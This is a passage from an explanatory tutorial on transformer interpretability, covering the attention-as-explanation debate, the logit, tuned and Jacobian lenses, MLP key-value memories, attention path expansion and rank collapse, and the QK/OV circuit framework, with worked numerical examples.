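Here θ holds the classifier's weights and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different attention weights should give different predictions.

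In their first test, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients (how sensitive the output is to each word) and with the effect of deleting each word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37. Ignoring ties, this means the two measures put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For posts about baseball and hockey, the correlation was only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, though Jain and Wallace did not treat either as the truth about importance.

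The second test kept the hidden states and changed the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output, and a deliberate search could usually find very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", but the score was 0.01 with both.

Changing the attention weights doesn't change the prediction if every word has the same score. Suppose θ · h_t is −4.6 for every word in the review. Since the attention weights sum to 1, any choice of weights gives −4.6, and the prediction is σ(−4.6), or about 0.01. An LSTM can produce something like this because each hidden state may encode the sentiment of the whole review. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processed each word on its own, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Among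 the LSTMs, there was an exception for hospital notes that the model classified as indicating diabetes. A few words in these notes are enough to identify the diagnosis, and changing the attention did change the prediction.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, leaving aside any earlier processing. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether a text classifier's decision changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of cases with their standard recurrent models, neither removal changed the decision.

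They then removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, and did the same in order of gradient. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order. Decisions also changed after far fewer removals when the encoder used only neighbouring words, and after fewer still with no encoder at all. Without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order, or better. This fits the account above, in which recurrent encoders spread the evidence over many positions before attention is applied.

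### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, after disconnecting the attention layer from the parameters that compute it, so no trained model had produced those weights. An average film review has 179 words and the search had to match only a single number, so it would be surprising if it failed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

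They first checked whether the models needed attention at all. Setting all attention weights equal lowered the F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms, with 1 as the best value) from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. The news datasets are therefore poor test cases, since weights the model doesn't need can't explain its predictions. As a second baseline, they retrained the models with eight random seeds. For notes without diabetes, attention varied a good deal between these ordinary training runs, so large differences found by a search are less impressive.

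In their most interesting test, Wiegreffe and Pinter moved the attention weights to another model, which processed each word in isolation and used those weights to combine the results. The adversarial weights in the last row came from a full LSTM that they trained to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes (F1) | Anaemia (F1) | Short film reviews (F1) | Long film reviews (F1) |
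|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a model that had no access to the LSTM's hidden states, so they must contain some information about which words matter for the task. The adversarial weights did much worse on every dataset except anaemia.

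The same experiment also supports Jain and Wallace. On long film reviews, one of the adversarial LSTMs scored 0.906, level with the original, even though its attention was clearly different. Wiegreffe and Pinter said this should give pause to anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction. They distinguished a faithful explanation, which describes how the model actually reached its output, from a plausible one, which a person would find reasonable. Their results support using attention weights as evidence about which words are useful, but not the stronger claim that a map shows why the model decided as it did, which is probably what most readers of a heat map have in mind.

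None of the three papers tested a transformer. Jain and Wallace got comparable results with the transformer's scoring formula, but they applied it to LSTM states. Serrano and Smith said they had not examined multi-head attention or self-attention. The measured correlations are therefore weak evidence about BERT, and the title "Attention is not Explanation" is broader than the paper's evidence.

The likely cause of the trouble does apply to transformers, though, because from the second layer on, a head attends to vectors that already contain information from other positions. Transformers also add another problem. The LSTM classifiers passed all their evidence through one final weighted sum, which gave a single ranking of words to check. BERT has no such ranking because it has 144 sets of attention weights and a residual stream that carries information past every head.

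*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the purpose of using attention to explain predictions. It argued that researchers who want to rank input words by importance should use input saliency methods, which exist for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

### Weighting attention by what it moves

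Attention maps can mislead partly because they show only the attention weights A. Position s contributes the term A_{t,s} W_O W_V x_s to a head's output at position t, so the size of its contribution also depends on the length of the vector W_O W_V x_s. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed correcting for this by measuring the length of the whole term, including the weight.

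In one head in BERT's second layer, the lengths of these vectors ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Suppose this head gives a weight of 0.8 to a separator with the shortest vector and 0.2 to a word with the longest (the weights are invented). The separator contributes a vector of length 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.77, and the word contributes one of length 0.2 × 12.66 = 2.53. The word contributes more than three times as much as the separator, even though the map shows four times as much attention on the separator.

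BERT does something close to this. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between attention weight and vector length for separators, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The heads that attend most to separators therefore tend to take the shortest vectors from them. After the correction, separators generally contributed little, which supports the resting-place idea and explains why changing the attention to them had so little effect on BERT's loss. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were not systematically lower.

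The correction helped in a translation model too. Kobayashi and colleagues used attention to guess which German word corresponds to each English one, and compared the guesses with human annotations. In the best layer, the error rate fell from 29.8% with raw weights to 25.0% with corrected ones. Two older programs built for this task had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

The correction is modest for most tokens, since vector lengths within a head typically vary by about 22% around their average. It also ignores direction. Contributions of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both have length 3, but they cancel when the head adds them. A long vector also has no effect if no later layer reads the direction it points in.

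Kobayashi and colleagues suggested designing attention so that a head can collect almost no information without having to attend to a separator token. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) examines variants of softmax that allow this, using a simplified theoretical model. With ordinary softmax, heads that miss the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones, which makes the maps noisy, and the variants reduce this noise. The number of heads that could be removed with little loss was close to the number of heads minus the number of hidden features in the data, so a model with eight heads and three features could lose about five heads. We have no such count of features for real language, but the result gives one reason why a trained model might have more heads than it needs.

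### Heads that feed other heads

Elhage and colleagues adopted the same correction in their 2021 framework and proposed an answer to the dispute for attention-only transformers. When a head acts alone, reading token embeddings and writing directly to the logits, its attention pattern is a fair guide to what it does. Patterns become misleading when a later head uses an earlier head's output, which can affect both where the later head attends and what information it moves.

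In the invented model that read "the cat sat", for example, the head changed the vector at "sat" from (2, 0) to (2.277, 1.723). All of the second coordinate came from "the" and "cat", about nine tenths of it from "cat". Suppose another attention layer followed, with a head that put all its weight on "sat" but read only the second coordinate. Its map would show attention only to "sat", even though nearly everything it moved would be information about "cat". Correcting for vector length would not help, because the vector does come from that position. The mistake is to assume that the position still holds only its original word.

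How badly attention maps mislead therefore depends on how much a model's heads rely on one another, which researchers can determine only through experiments or by examining the weights. In a full transformer, MLP layers complicate this further by altering the vectors between attention layers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes attention maps as useful for generating hypotheses that researchers must then test by ablation or similar interventions. These tests are also hard to interpret if a head's effect depends on the context and on the other heads. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites evidence that it can, from work by Nam and colleagues the same year that learned a gate for every head.

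## Two early analyses: GPT-2's intermediate predictions and paths through pure attention

An attention map covers one head in one layer, but two early analyses examined the whole stack of layers. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist converted GPT-2's residual stream into a prediction after every layer. In 2021, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas multiplied out a stack of attention layers into a sum with one term for each route through the heads.

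### The logit lens

A transformer's last step multiplies the final residual-stream vector by W_U to get logits. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied this step to the vectors from earlier layers too and called the method the logit lens. Let h_ℓ be the vector at layer ℓ and F_ℓ(h_ℓ) what that layer adds to it. The model's real output is

logits = W_U norm(h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ) + F_{ℓ+1}(h_{ℓ+1}) + …)

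where norm is layer normalisation. The logit lens drops everything the remaining layers would add:

lens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(h_ℓ)

The method needs no training. In the invented model that read "the cat sat", which has no normalisation, the lens gives these probabilities at "sat":

| Stage | Stream at "sat" | the | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After embedding | (2, 0) | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
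| After attention | (2.277, 1.723) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| After the MLP layer | (2.277, 2.831) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.80 |

The lens shows the probability of "down" rising from 0.21 to 0.57 after the attention layer, but removing the head raises the final probability to 0.93, because the head also reduces the neuron's activity. The lens gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that point, so it can be a poor guide to how a layer affects the final answer.

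nostalgebraist tried the lens on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, 1,600 coordinates in its stream and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The test text came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Readings from the earliest layers were often nonsense. Later ones were usually words of the right general kind, and these gradually turned into the final prediction. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", one early guess was "oreceptor", which later gave way to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the model moved from "million" to a comma and never settled on the correct "billion". In most cases the middle layers had already ranked the model's eventual choice near the top.

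Training only requires the last vector to give sensible predictions when multiplied by W_U, so a model could in principle rotate its vectors at every layer, keeping all the information but making the intermediate readings meaningless. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't. First, each layer adds to the stream, so it is easiest to keep the existing coordinates. Second, training usually penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. Four steps of 0.25 cover the same distance as one step of 1, but their squares add up to 0.25 instead of 1.

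How GPT-2 retains its input was harder to explain. After the first layer, the readings almost never looked like the current token, yet the model can copy a rare word from earlier in a text, so it must retain the word somehow. In one test passage, "plasma" appeared once, after the words "when people say". When those three words appeared again, the model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the last few layers.

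Readers of the post suggested comparing each layer with the input as well as the output. In this comparison, the input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, which is low for a prediction but far above most of the vocabulary. "Plasma" was unusually well preserved at its first appearance. Looking only at the top guess was therefore part of the reason the input had seemed to disappear. nostalgebraist had already warned that the stream probably contains information that no list of next tokens can show.

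### The tuned lens

The logit lens works less well on many other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) reported in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers, the opposite of what happened in GPT-2.

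Even plausible readings can be systematically wrong. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the averages from the final layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far apart probability distributions are, was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. It was 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times larger than the other. So when the lens shows a token becoming more likely from one layer to the next, the reason may be that the lens's probabilities for that token were too low in all texts at the earlier layer, rather than that the model computed new evidence for it.

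One cause is the dropped terms. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to the stream in every text, the model can rely on it, but the logit lens replaces it with zero. Another cause is that the same information may lie along different directions at different layers. The tuned lens corrects for both by learning a vector b_ℓ and a matrix A_ℓ (here not an attention pattern) for each layer:

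tuned lens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ, with the model held fixed, so that the readings match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. The readings had much less bias than the logit lens's and predicted the next token better in all the model families tested.

Like any probe, the tuned lens might use information that the model doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the stream that most affected the tuned lens, then erased each one from the model. In one layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

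The researchers also used the sequence of readings across layers to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that try to hijack a model. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a simpler method that used the vectors from one middle layer did as well on those five, so these results give little reason to prefer the lens.

### The Jacobian lens and J++

The tuned lens is trained to anticipate the final answer. That is a drawback for anyone who wants to see the steps that lead to it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the learned correction with an average derivative:

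J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The derivative, a matrix called a Jacobian, measures how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t would change the final stream at position t′. The average covers 1,000 passages of text and every t′ from t onwards. The lens therefore picks up words that the current vector would make the model more likely to produce, whether next or later. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, gives the logit lens.

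The invented model shows the effect of the averaging. Suppose the stream after attention is (a, b). If a is larger than b, the neuron is active and the final stream is (a, 2a − b); otherwise it stays at (a, b). The derivatives of the second coordinate are (2, −1) in the first case and (0, 1) in the second. If the neuron is active at half of all positions, their average is (1, 0), and the Jacobian lens turns (2.277, 1.723) into (2.277, 2.277). This gives a logit of 2.28 for "down", compared with 1.72 from the logit lens and a true final value of 2.83. The Jacobian lens includes the neuron's average effect but doesn't account for the neuron being active in this particular sentence.

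Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The answer to one of their prompts is "red", which the model reaches by way of "Mars". With layers numbered so that the last is 100, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it gave only fragments such as "vah".

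They then tested the lenses on six sets of prompts where the model had to work out a known concept that didn't appear in the input and wasn't the next token. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

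The order was reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. This fits the Jacobian lens's purpose. It was designed to find intermediate concepts, so a comparison of those concepts favours it, and which lens is better depends on what the reader wants to know. But one finding counts against the tuned lens for either purpose. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, its matrix did almost nothing, and its advantage over the logit lens came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input, so its good predictions at those depths were mostly guesses about text in general.

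The Jacobian lens has limits too. Its readings are mostly noise in that first third, and in its basic form it can identify only concepts that fit in a single token. The few lens directions active at any one time account for no more than 10% of the variation in the stream. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes the space these directions define as only a hoped-for approximation of the model's real working space.

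Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, addressed the noise. A plain average gives equal weight to positions whose derivatives are erratic. Their J++ lens sorts the vectors at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian J_{ℓ,c} for each cluster c, and combines them with learned weights w_c:

J++_ℓ = Σ_c w_c J_{ℓ,c}

In practice the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The method also modifies backpropagation when computing the derivatives and filters out spurious tokens at the end. The result is still one matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the method finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the original, but they present this as an early, informal result. Many variants have since appeared, and mischief (2026) arranged them in a family tree in *the logit lens zoo*.

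### MLP layers as key-value memories

Multiplying by W_U can also turn a model's weights into words. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied it to the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer. Without biases, an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = Σ_i f(k_i · x) v_i

where f is the nonlinear function, k_i holds the input weights of neuron i and v_i its output weights. Geva and colleagues called k_i a key and v_i a value. (These are fixed weights, unlike the keys and values in attention, which depend on the text.) They suggested that each key detects a pattern in the text so far and that its value promotes the tokens likely to come next. The neuron in the invented model fits this description. Its key, (1, −1), responds to "sat", and multiplying its value, (0, 2), by W_U gives a logit of 2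 for "down" and 0 for everything else.

To test the first half of the idea, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons, ten from each layer. For each neuron, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and an average of 3.6. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the examples. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". Higher layers had more patterns based on meaning, such as text about television shows.

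This shows that a neuron's strongest examples usually have something in common, but not how the neuron responds to the rest of the text. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron also suggests that many neurons respond to several things. Geva and colleagues argued that three random sentences would be unlikely to share a pattern. But the top 25 sentences along any direction in the stream may resemble one another, so a better test would compare neurons with random directions.

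The evidence for the second half was weaker. The researchers multiplied each neuron's value by the output embeddings and checked whether the top token was the one that followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose to at most 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% by chance. The method assumes that all layers use the same coordinates as the output, so the low rate in early layers may be partly due to the same problem that affects the logit lens.

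A single neuron also rarely decides a prediction. Between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active at a time, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its neurons. When an MLP layer changed the stream's top token, the new one was usually a third token, a compromise between the stream's earlier prediction and the layer's, and seldom the layer's own top token. This agrees with the gradual refinement that nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2.

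Later researchers have been more optimistic about reading neurons directly. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds neurons nearly as interpretable as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that split a model's activity into more readable parts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that most neurons can now be understood in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

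### Splitting attention into paths

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied transformers with the MLP layers removed to find out what attention can do alone.

Let X be a table with one row for each position's vector. A head with attention pattern A replaces each row with a weighted average of the rows, AX, and then transforms every row with the same matrix W, the product of its value and output weights. (W stands on the right because the vectors are rows.) Take two layers with two heads each, a and b in the first and c and d in the second. Without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so create the residual stream, the layers compute

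X₁ = A_a X W_a + A_b X W_b

X₂ = A_c X₁ W_c + A_d X₁ W_d

Substituting the first line into the second gives

X₂ = A_c A_a X W_a W_c + A_c A_b X W_b W_c + A_d A_a X W_a W_d + A_d A_b X W_b W_d

Each term is a path through one head per layer. In the first term, head a moves information between positions, then head c moves it again. The attention patterns multiply on the left and the weights on the right. With H heads in each of L layers, there are H^L such paths, all of length L.

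Skip connections let a path bypass a layer. The first line becomes X₁ = X + A_a X W_a + A_b X W_b, and the second gains X₁ in the same way. The expansion then has five further terms: X itself, and one term for each of the four heads acting alone. In general, the number of paths through exactly l heads is

(L choose l) × H^l

The first factor is the number of ways to choose which l layers the path uses, and the second is the number of ways to choose a head in each of those layers. The total over all lengths is (H + 1)^L, because at each layer a path can go through one of H heads or bypass the layer. With 12 layers of 12 heads, as in BERT-base, there are 8.9 trillion paths without skip connections and 23.3 trillion with them. Of those 23.3 trillion, only 144 go through a single head, and about three quarters go through 11 or 12.

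The expansion is exact, but the paths are not independent. The second layer's patterns A_c and A_d depend on X₁, which contains the output of both heads in the first layer, so removing one path's contribution from X₁ would generally change the patterns in the other paths.

### Why repeated attention makes positions alike

Attention averages vectors, and repeated averaging removes differences. To see how quickly, take two positions with a single coordinate each, r and −r, and let the query, key and value all equal the input. The first position's score is r² with itself and −r² with the other. After softmax and averaging, its new value is r × tanh(r²), and the other position's is the negative of that. Starting from r = 1:

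| Layer | r before | Weight each position gives itself | r after | r after, if the weight stayed at 0.881 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.398 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.398 | 0.579 | 0.063 | 0.442 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.502 | 0.0002 | 0.336 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.500 | 0.00000000001 | 0.256 |

With fixed weights, each layer shrinks the difference by the same factor. Real attention weights depend on the vectors, so as the positions become more alike, the weights become more even and the next layer shrinks the difference by a greater proportion. When r is small, tanh(r²) is close to r², so each layer roughly cubes r.

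Dong and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for any number of positions and heads. They write res(X) for what remains of X after subtracting the single row that comes closest to all its rows. If res(X) is zero, every position has the same vector and the table has rank one. For a network of L attention layers with no skip connections or MLP layers,

‖res(output)‖ ≤ (4βH / √d_head)^((3^L − 1)/2) × ‖res(X)‖^(3^L)

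Here ‖ ‖ measures size and β is an upper limit on the size of the heads' weights. Each layer leaves a difference no larger than a constant times the cube of the previous one. If the constant is 1 and the difference starts at 0.5, the limits after one, two and three layers are 0.125, 0.002 and 0.000000007. The exponent 3^L grows exponentially with depth, so the paper calls the collapse doubly exponential.

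The bound does not guarantee collapse if the weights or the initial differences are large. With a constant of 1 and a starting difference of 2, it allows a difference of 8 after one layer and 512 after two. However, Dong and colleagues found collapse well beyond the range where the bound guarantees it. When they removed the skip connections from BERT and two related models, the positions rapidly became alike, both before and after training.

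Skip connections can prevent this by keeping the original vectors in the sum. In the example above, the update becomes r + r × tanh(r²), so r goes from 1 to 1.76 to 3.52 and the positions stay distinct. The general proof shows that skip connections make it possible to avoid collapse, for instance when the heads add nothing, but not that every trained model will avoid it. Dong and colleagues left a tight lower bound as an open problem. They also argued that layer normalisation doesn't help, because rescaling the vectors can't raise the rank of the table.

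MLP layers can slow the collapse by magnifying small differences. In the bound, they multiply the constant by λ, the largest factor by which an MLP layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. They can't undo a complete collapse, since an MLP layer gives identical outputs at positions with identical vectors. In the experiment with BERT, they didn't visibly slow the collapse, perhaps because removing the skip connections gave them inputs unlike those in training.

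If long paths lose most of their information, trained models should rely on short ones. Dong and colleagues tested this in six-layer models with two or three heads per layer, trained to memorise random labels, sort letters or find the outer points of a set. They measured the trained models' accuracy using only paths of one length at a time. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. They concluded that such networks behave like collections of shallow ones. This conclusion is reasonable for these tasks, but the models were small, and testing each path length separately could miss the contribution of long paths that only correct the output of shorter ones.

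### Reading the sum and splitting it

The logit lens gives the running total for each logit at a given depth. If we ignore normalisation, subtracting the total before a layer from the total after it gives that layer's direct contribution to the logit. In the invented model, attention adds 1.72 to the logit for "down" and the MLP layer adds 1.11. Researchers later called this kind of calculation direct logit attribution. It measures how much a layer directly raises or lowers a token's logit, but it doesn't show where the layer got the information.

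In the path expansion, the term A_c A_a X W_a W_c isolates what head c passes on from head a, which an attention map of head c would not show. Dong and colleagues used such terms to prove a general limit and did not need to interpret them individually. Elhage and colleagues credited this work for the structure of their own expansion of the logits in the 2021 framework, where they used the weights of trained models to interpret the terms one by one.

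## The 2021 framework: rewriting a transformer as a sum of contributions

Elhage and colleagues rewrote the transformer in the form easiest to read, even though running a model that way would be very slow. They said most of the mathematics was already known, and that their contribution was to use it for interpretability.

Elhage and colleagues also simplified the transformer. Their biggest omission was the MLP layers, on which they had made much less progress than on attention. They called this a major weakness of the work. They left out biases too, the constants that a layer adds to its results, but this matters little because a bias can be treated as a weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1.

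### Splitting a logit into contributions

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the current token's embedding and everything the layers added. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding, so

logits = W_U × embedding + Σ W_U × (output of each head) + Σ W_U × (output of each MLP layer)

Each logit is therefore a sum with one number per component, and these are the numbers that direct logit attribution calculates. For the invented model at "sat", including its neuron, they are:

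| Component | Adds to the stream | the | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "sat" | (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | −2.00 | 0 |
| Attention head | (0.277, 1.723) | 0.14 | 0 | −0.28 | 1.72 |
| Neuron | (0, 1.108) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 |
| Total | (2.277, 2.831) | 1.14 | 0 | −2.28 | 2.83 |

The head's contribution splits further by source position. Of its 1.723 for "down", 1.536 comes from "cat", 0.187 from "the" and nothing from "sat".

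Softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount, so only differences between logits matter. It is therefore often clearer to split the difference between two tokens' logits into contributions. "Down" has a logit 1.69 higher than "the", which makes it 5.4 times as likely. The embedding contributes −1.00 to this difference, the head 1.58 and the neuron 1.11.

*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) gives an example from an ordinary 12-layer language model, which continued "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Two MLP neurons stood out, one in layer 10 that promotes words such as "best", "worst" and "first", and one in layer 11 that promotes "hell", "dead" and "crime". "Worst" fits both sets of words. The attention heads seemed to promote unrelated tokens and ranked "worst" below 44,000 others.

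But the heads must have mattered, because only attention can bring information about "best of times" to the last position. Direct logit attribution leaves out the effects a component has through later layers, which is also why it gives the wrong result for the head in the invented model.

### Virtual weights

To trace effects of one layer on another, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the weights that connect them through the stream. If an earlier layer writes with output weights W_O¹ and a later one reads with input weights W_I², the product

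W_I² W_O¹

gives the strength of the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between. They called these products virtual weights.

The invented neuron adds (0, 2) to the stream for each unit of activity. Suppose a neuron several layers later has input weights (1, −0.5). The virtual weight is 1 × 0 + (−0.5) × 2 = −1, so each unit of activity in the first neuron lowers the later neuron's input by 1. If the later neuron's input weights were (1, 0), the virtual weight would be 0, and the first neuron would have no direct effect on it. Components can therefore share the stream without interacting if they use different directions. Attention heads can do this easily because each often reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands.

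Virtual weights resemble the expanded weights researchers used on InceptionV1, but apart from normalisation they describe the direct connection between two layers exactly, because the stream carries the earlier layer's output to the later one unchanged. They leave out indirect routes, where layers in between can read that output and pass on something based on it.

Another advantage is that virtual weights don't depend on the stream's arbitrary axes. A rotation R turns W_O¹ into R W_O¹ and W_I² into W_I² R⁻¹, and the two rotations cancel in the product. Partly for this reason, Elhage and colleagues preferred to split the stream into the separate connections that run through it, rather than treat the stream itself as the main object of study, as in the logit lens.

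Far more neurons also use the residual stream than it has dimensions. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have written to the stream, and a similar number will read from it later. These neurons can't all have orthogonal directions, so Elhage and colleagues expected them to communicate in superposition. Some virtual weights may then be nonzero only because unrelated features overlap. A later section on interference weights covers this problem.

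Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. For example, a neuron that reads (1, 0) and writes (−1, 0) would turn (3, 5) into (0, 5), clearing the first coordinate for other uses. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose input and output weights pointed in nearly opposite directions, and heads that mostly attended to the current token and wrote roughly the negative of what they read. We would expect both if these components free up space, but the researchers described them only as hints. Such components might also delete information only in certain contexts.

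### Treating heads separately

Vaswani and colleagues described an attention layer as a single unit. It stacks the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that vector by one large output matrix. Cutting the matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head, shows that this is the same as adding up separate heads:

[W_O¹ W_O² …] × (r¹, r², …) = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + …

Suppose two heads have d_head = 1 and results 3 and 4, and the columns of the output matrix are (1, 2) and (0, −1). Multiplying the stacked vector (3, 4) by the whole matrix gives (3, 2). Multiplying each head's result by its own column gives 3 × (1, 2) = (3, 6) and 4 × (0, −1) = (0, −4), which also add up to (3, 2).

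Programmers use the stacked version because one large multiplication is faster. The sum is easier to interpret because it shows that heads in the same layer work independently. A head's output isn't available to other heads until the next layer.

### The QK and OV circuits

Once a head has its attention pattern A, it applies W_V to each position's vector, averages the results across positions using A, and applies W_O to each average. Only the middle step mixes positions, so the other two can be combined:

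h(x) = (Id ⊗ W_O) (A ⊗ Id) (Id ⊗ W_V) x = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

In a term written with ⊗, the left side acts across positions and the right side acts on each position's vector. Id leaves its side unchanged. When two such terms are multiplied, their left sides multiply together and so do their right sides, which gives A on the left and W_O W_V on the right.

The attention pattern also simplifies. The score between a current position t and a source position s is the dot product of W_Q x_t and W_K x_s, which equals x_tᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_s. (The raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns.) For all positions at once,

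A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

Elhage and colleagues called the combined matrices W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V. W_QK determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what information it moves and how it writes the result.

The matrices W_Q and W_K have no meaning on their own. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves all the scores the same, so asking what one coordinate of a query means is no more useful than asking about one coordinate of the stream. In the small models, W_QK is a 768 × 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because its two factors share a dimension of 64. The factors have 98,304 entries between them, while W_QK has 589,824, so it is wasteful to compute W_QK in full.

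In the first layer, heads read token embeddings directly, so the circuits can extend all the way to tokens. The full QK circuit is W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, a table of scores for every pair of tokens. The full OV circuit is W_U W_OV W_E, a table of how much each source token changes each logit if the head gives it all its attention. This table shows the OV circuit of the invented model, with the QK scores for the current token "sat":

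| Source token | QK score from "sat" | the | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| cat | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| sat | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| down | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With the attention weights for "the cat sat", the head's contribution to "down" is 0.187 × 1 + 0.768 × 2 + 0.045 × 0 = 1.723, the same as before. The table also covers sentences that nobody has run through the model, including ones that contain "down".

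Suppose W_OV swapped the two coordinates instead of leaving them alone. The head would still give "cat" a weight of 0.768, but "cat" would now raise "the" and lower "sat" instead of raising "down". A change to W_OV can therefore change what the head moves without changing its attention weights. But the QK and OV circuits read the same stream, so an earlier head can affect both in later layers.

### Freezing the attention patterns

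Softmax is the only nonlinear step left in a model without MLP layers or normalisation. Elhage and colleagues removed it by imagining that they ran the model twice. The first run records every attention pattern. The second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. For a model with one attention layer, the second run computes

logits = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E) × tokens

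where each token is a vector with a 1 in its own place in the vocabulary and 0 elsewhere. Everything in the brackets is now fixed, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The first term is the direct path from the current token to the prediction, and each head adds one more. With more layers, the sum gains the longer paths that Dong and colleagues described.

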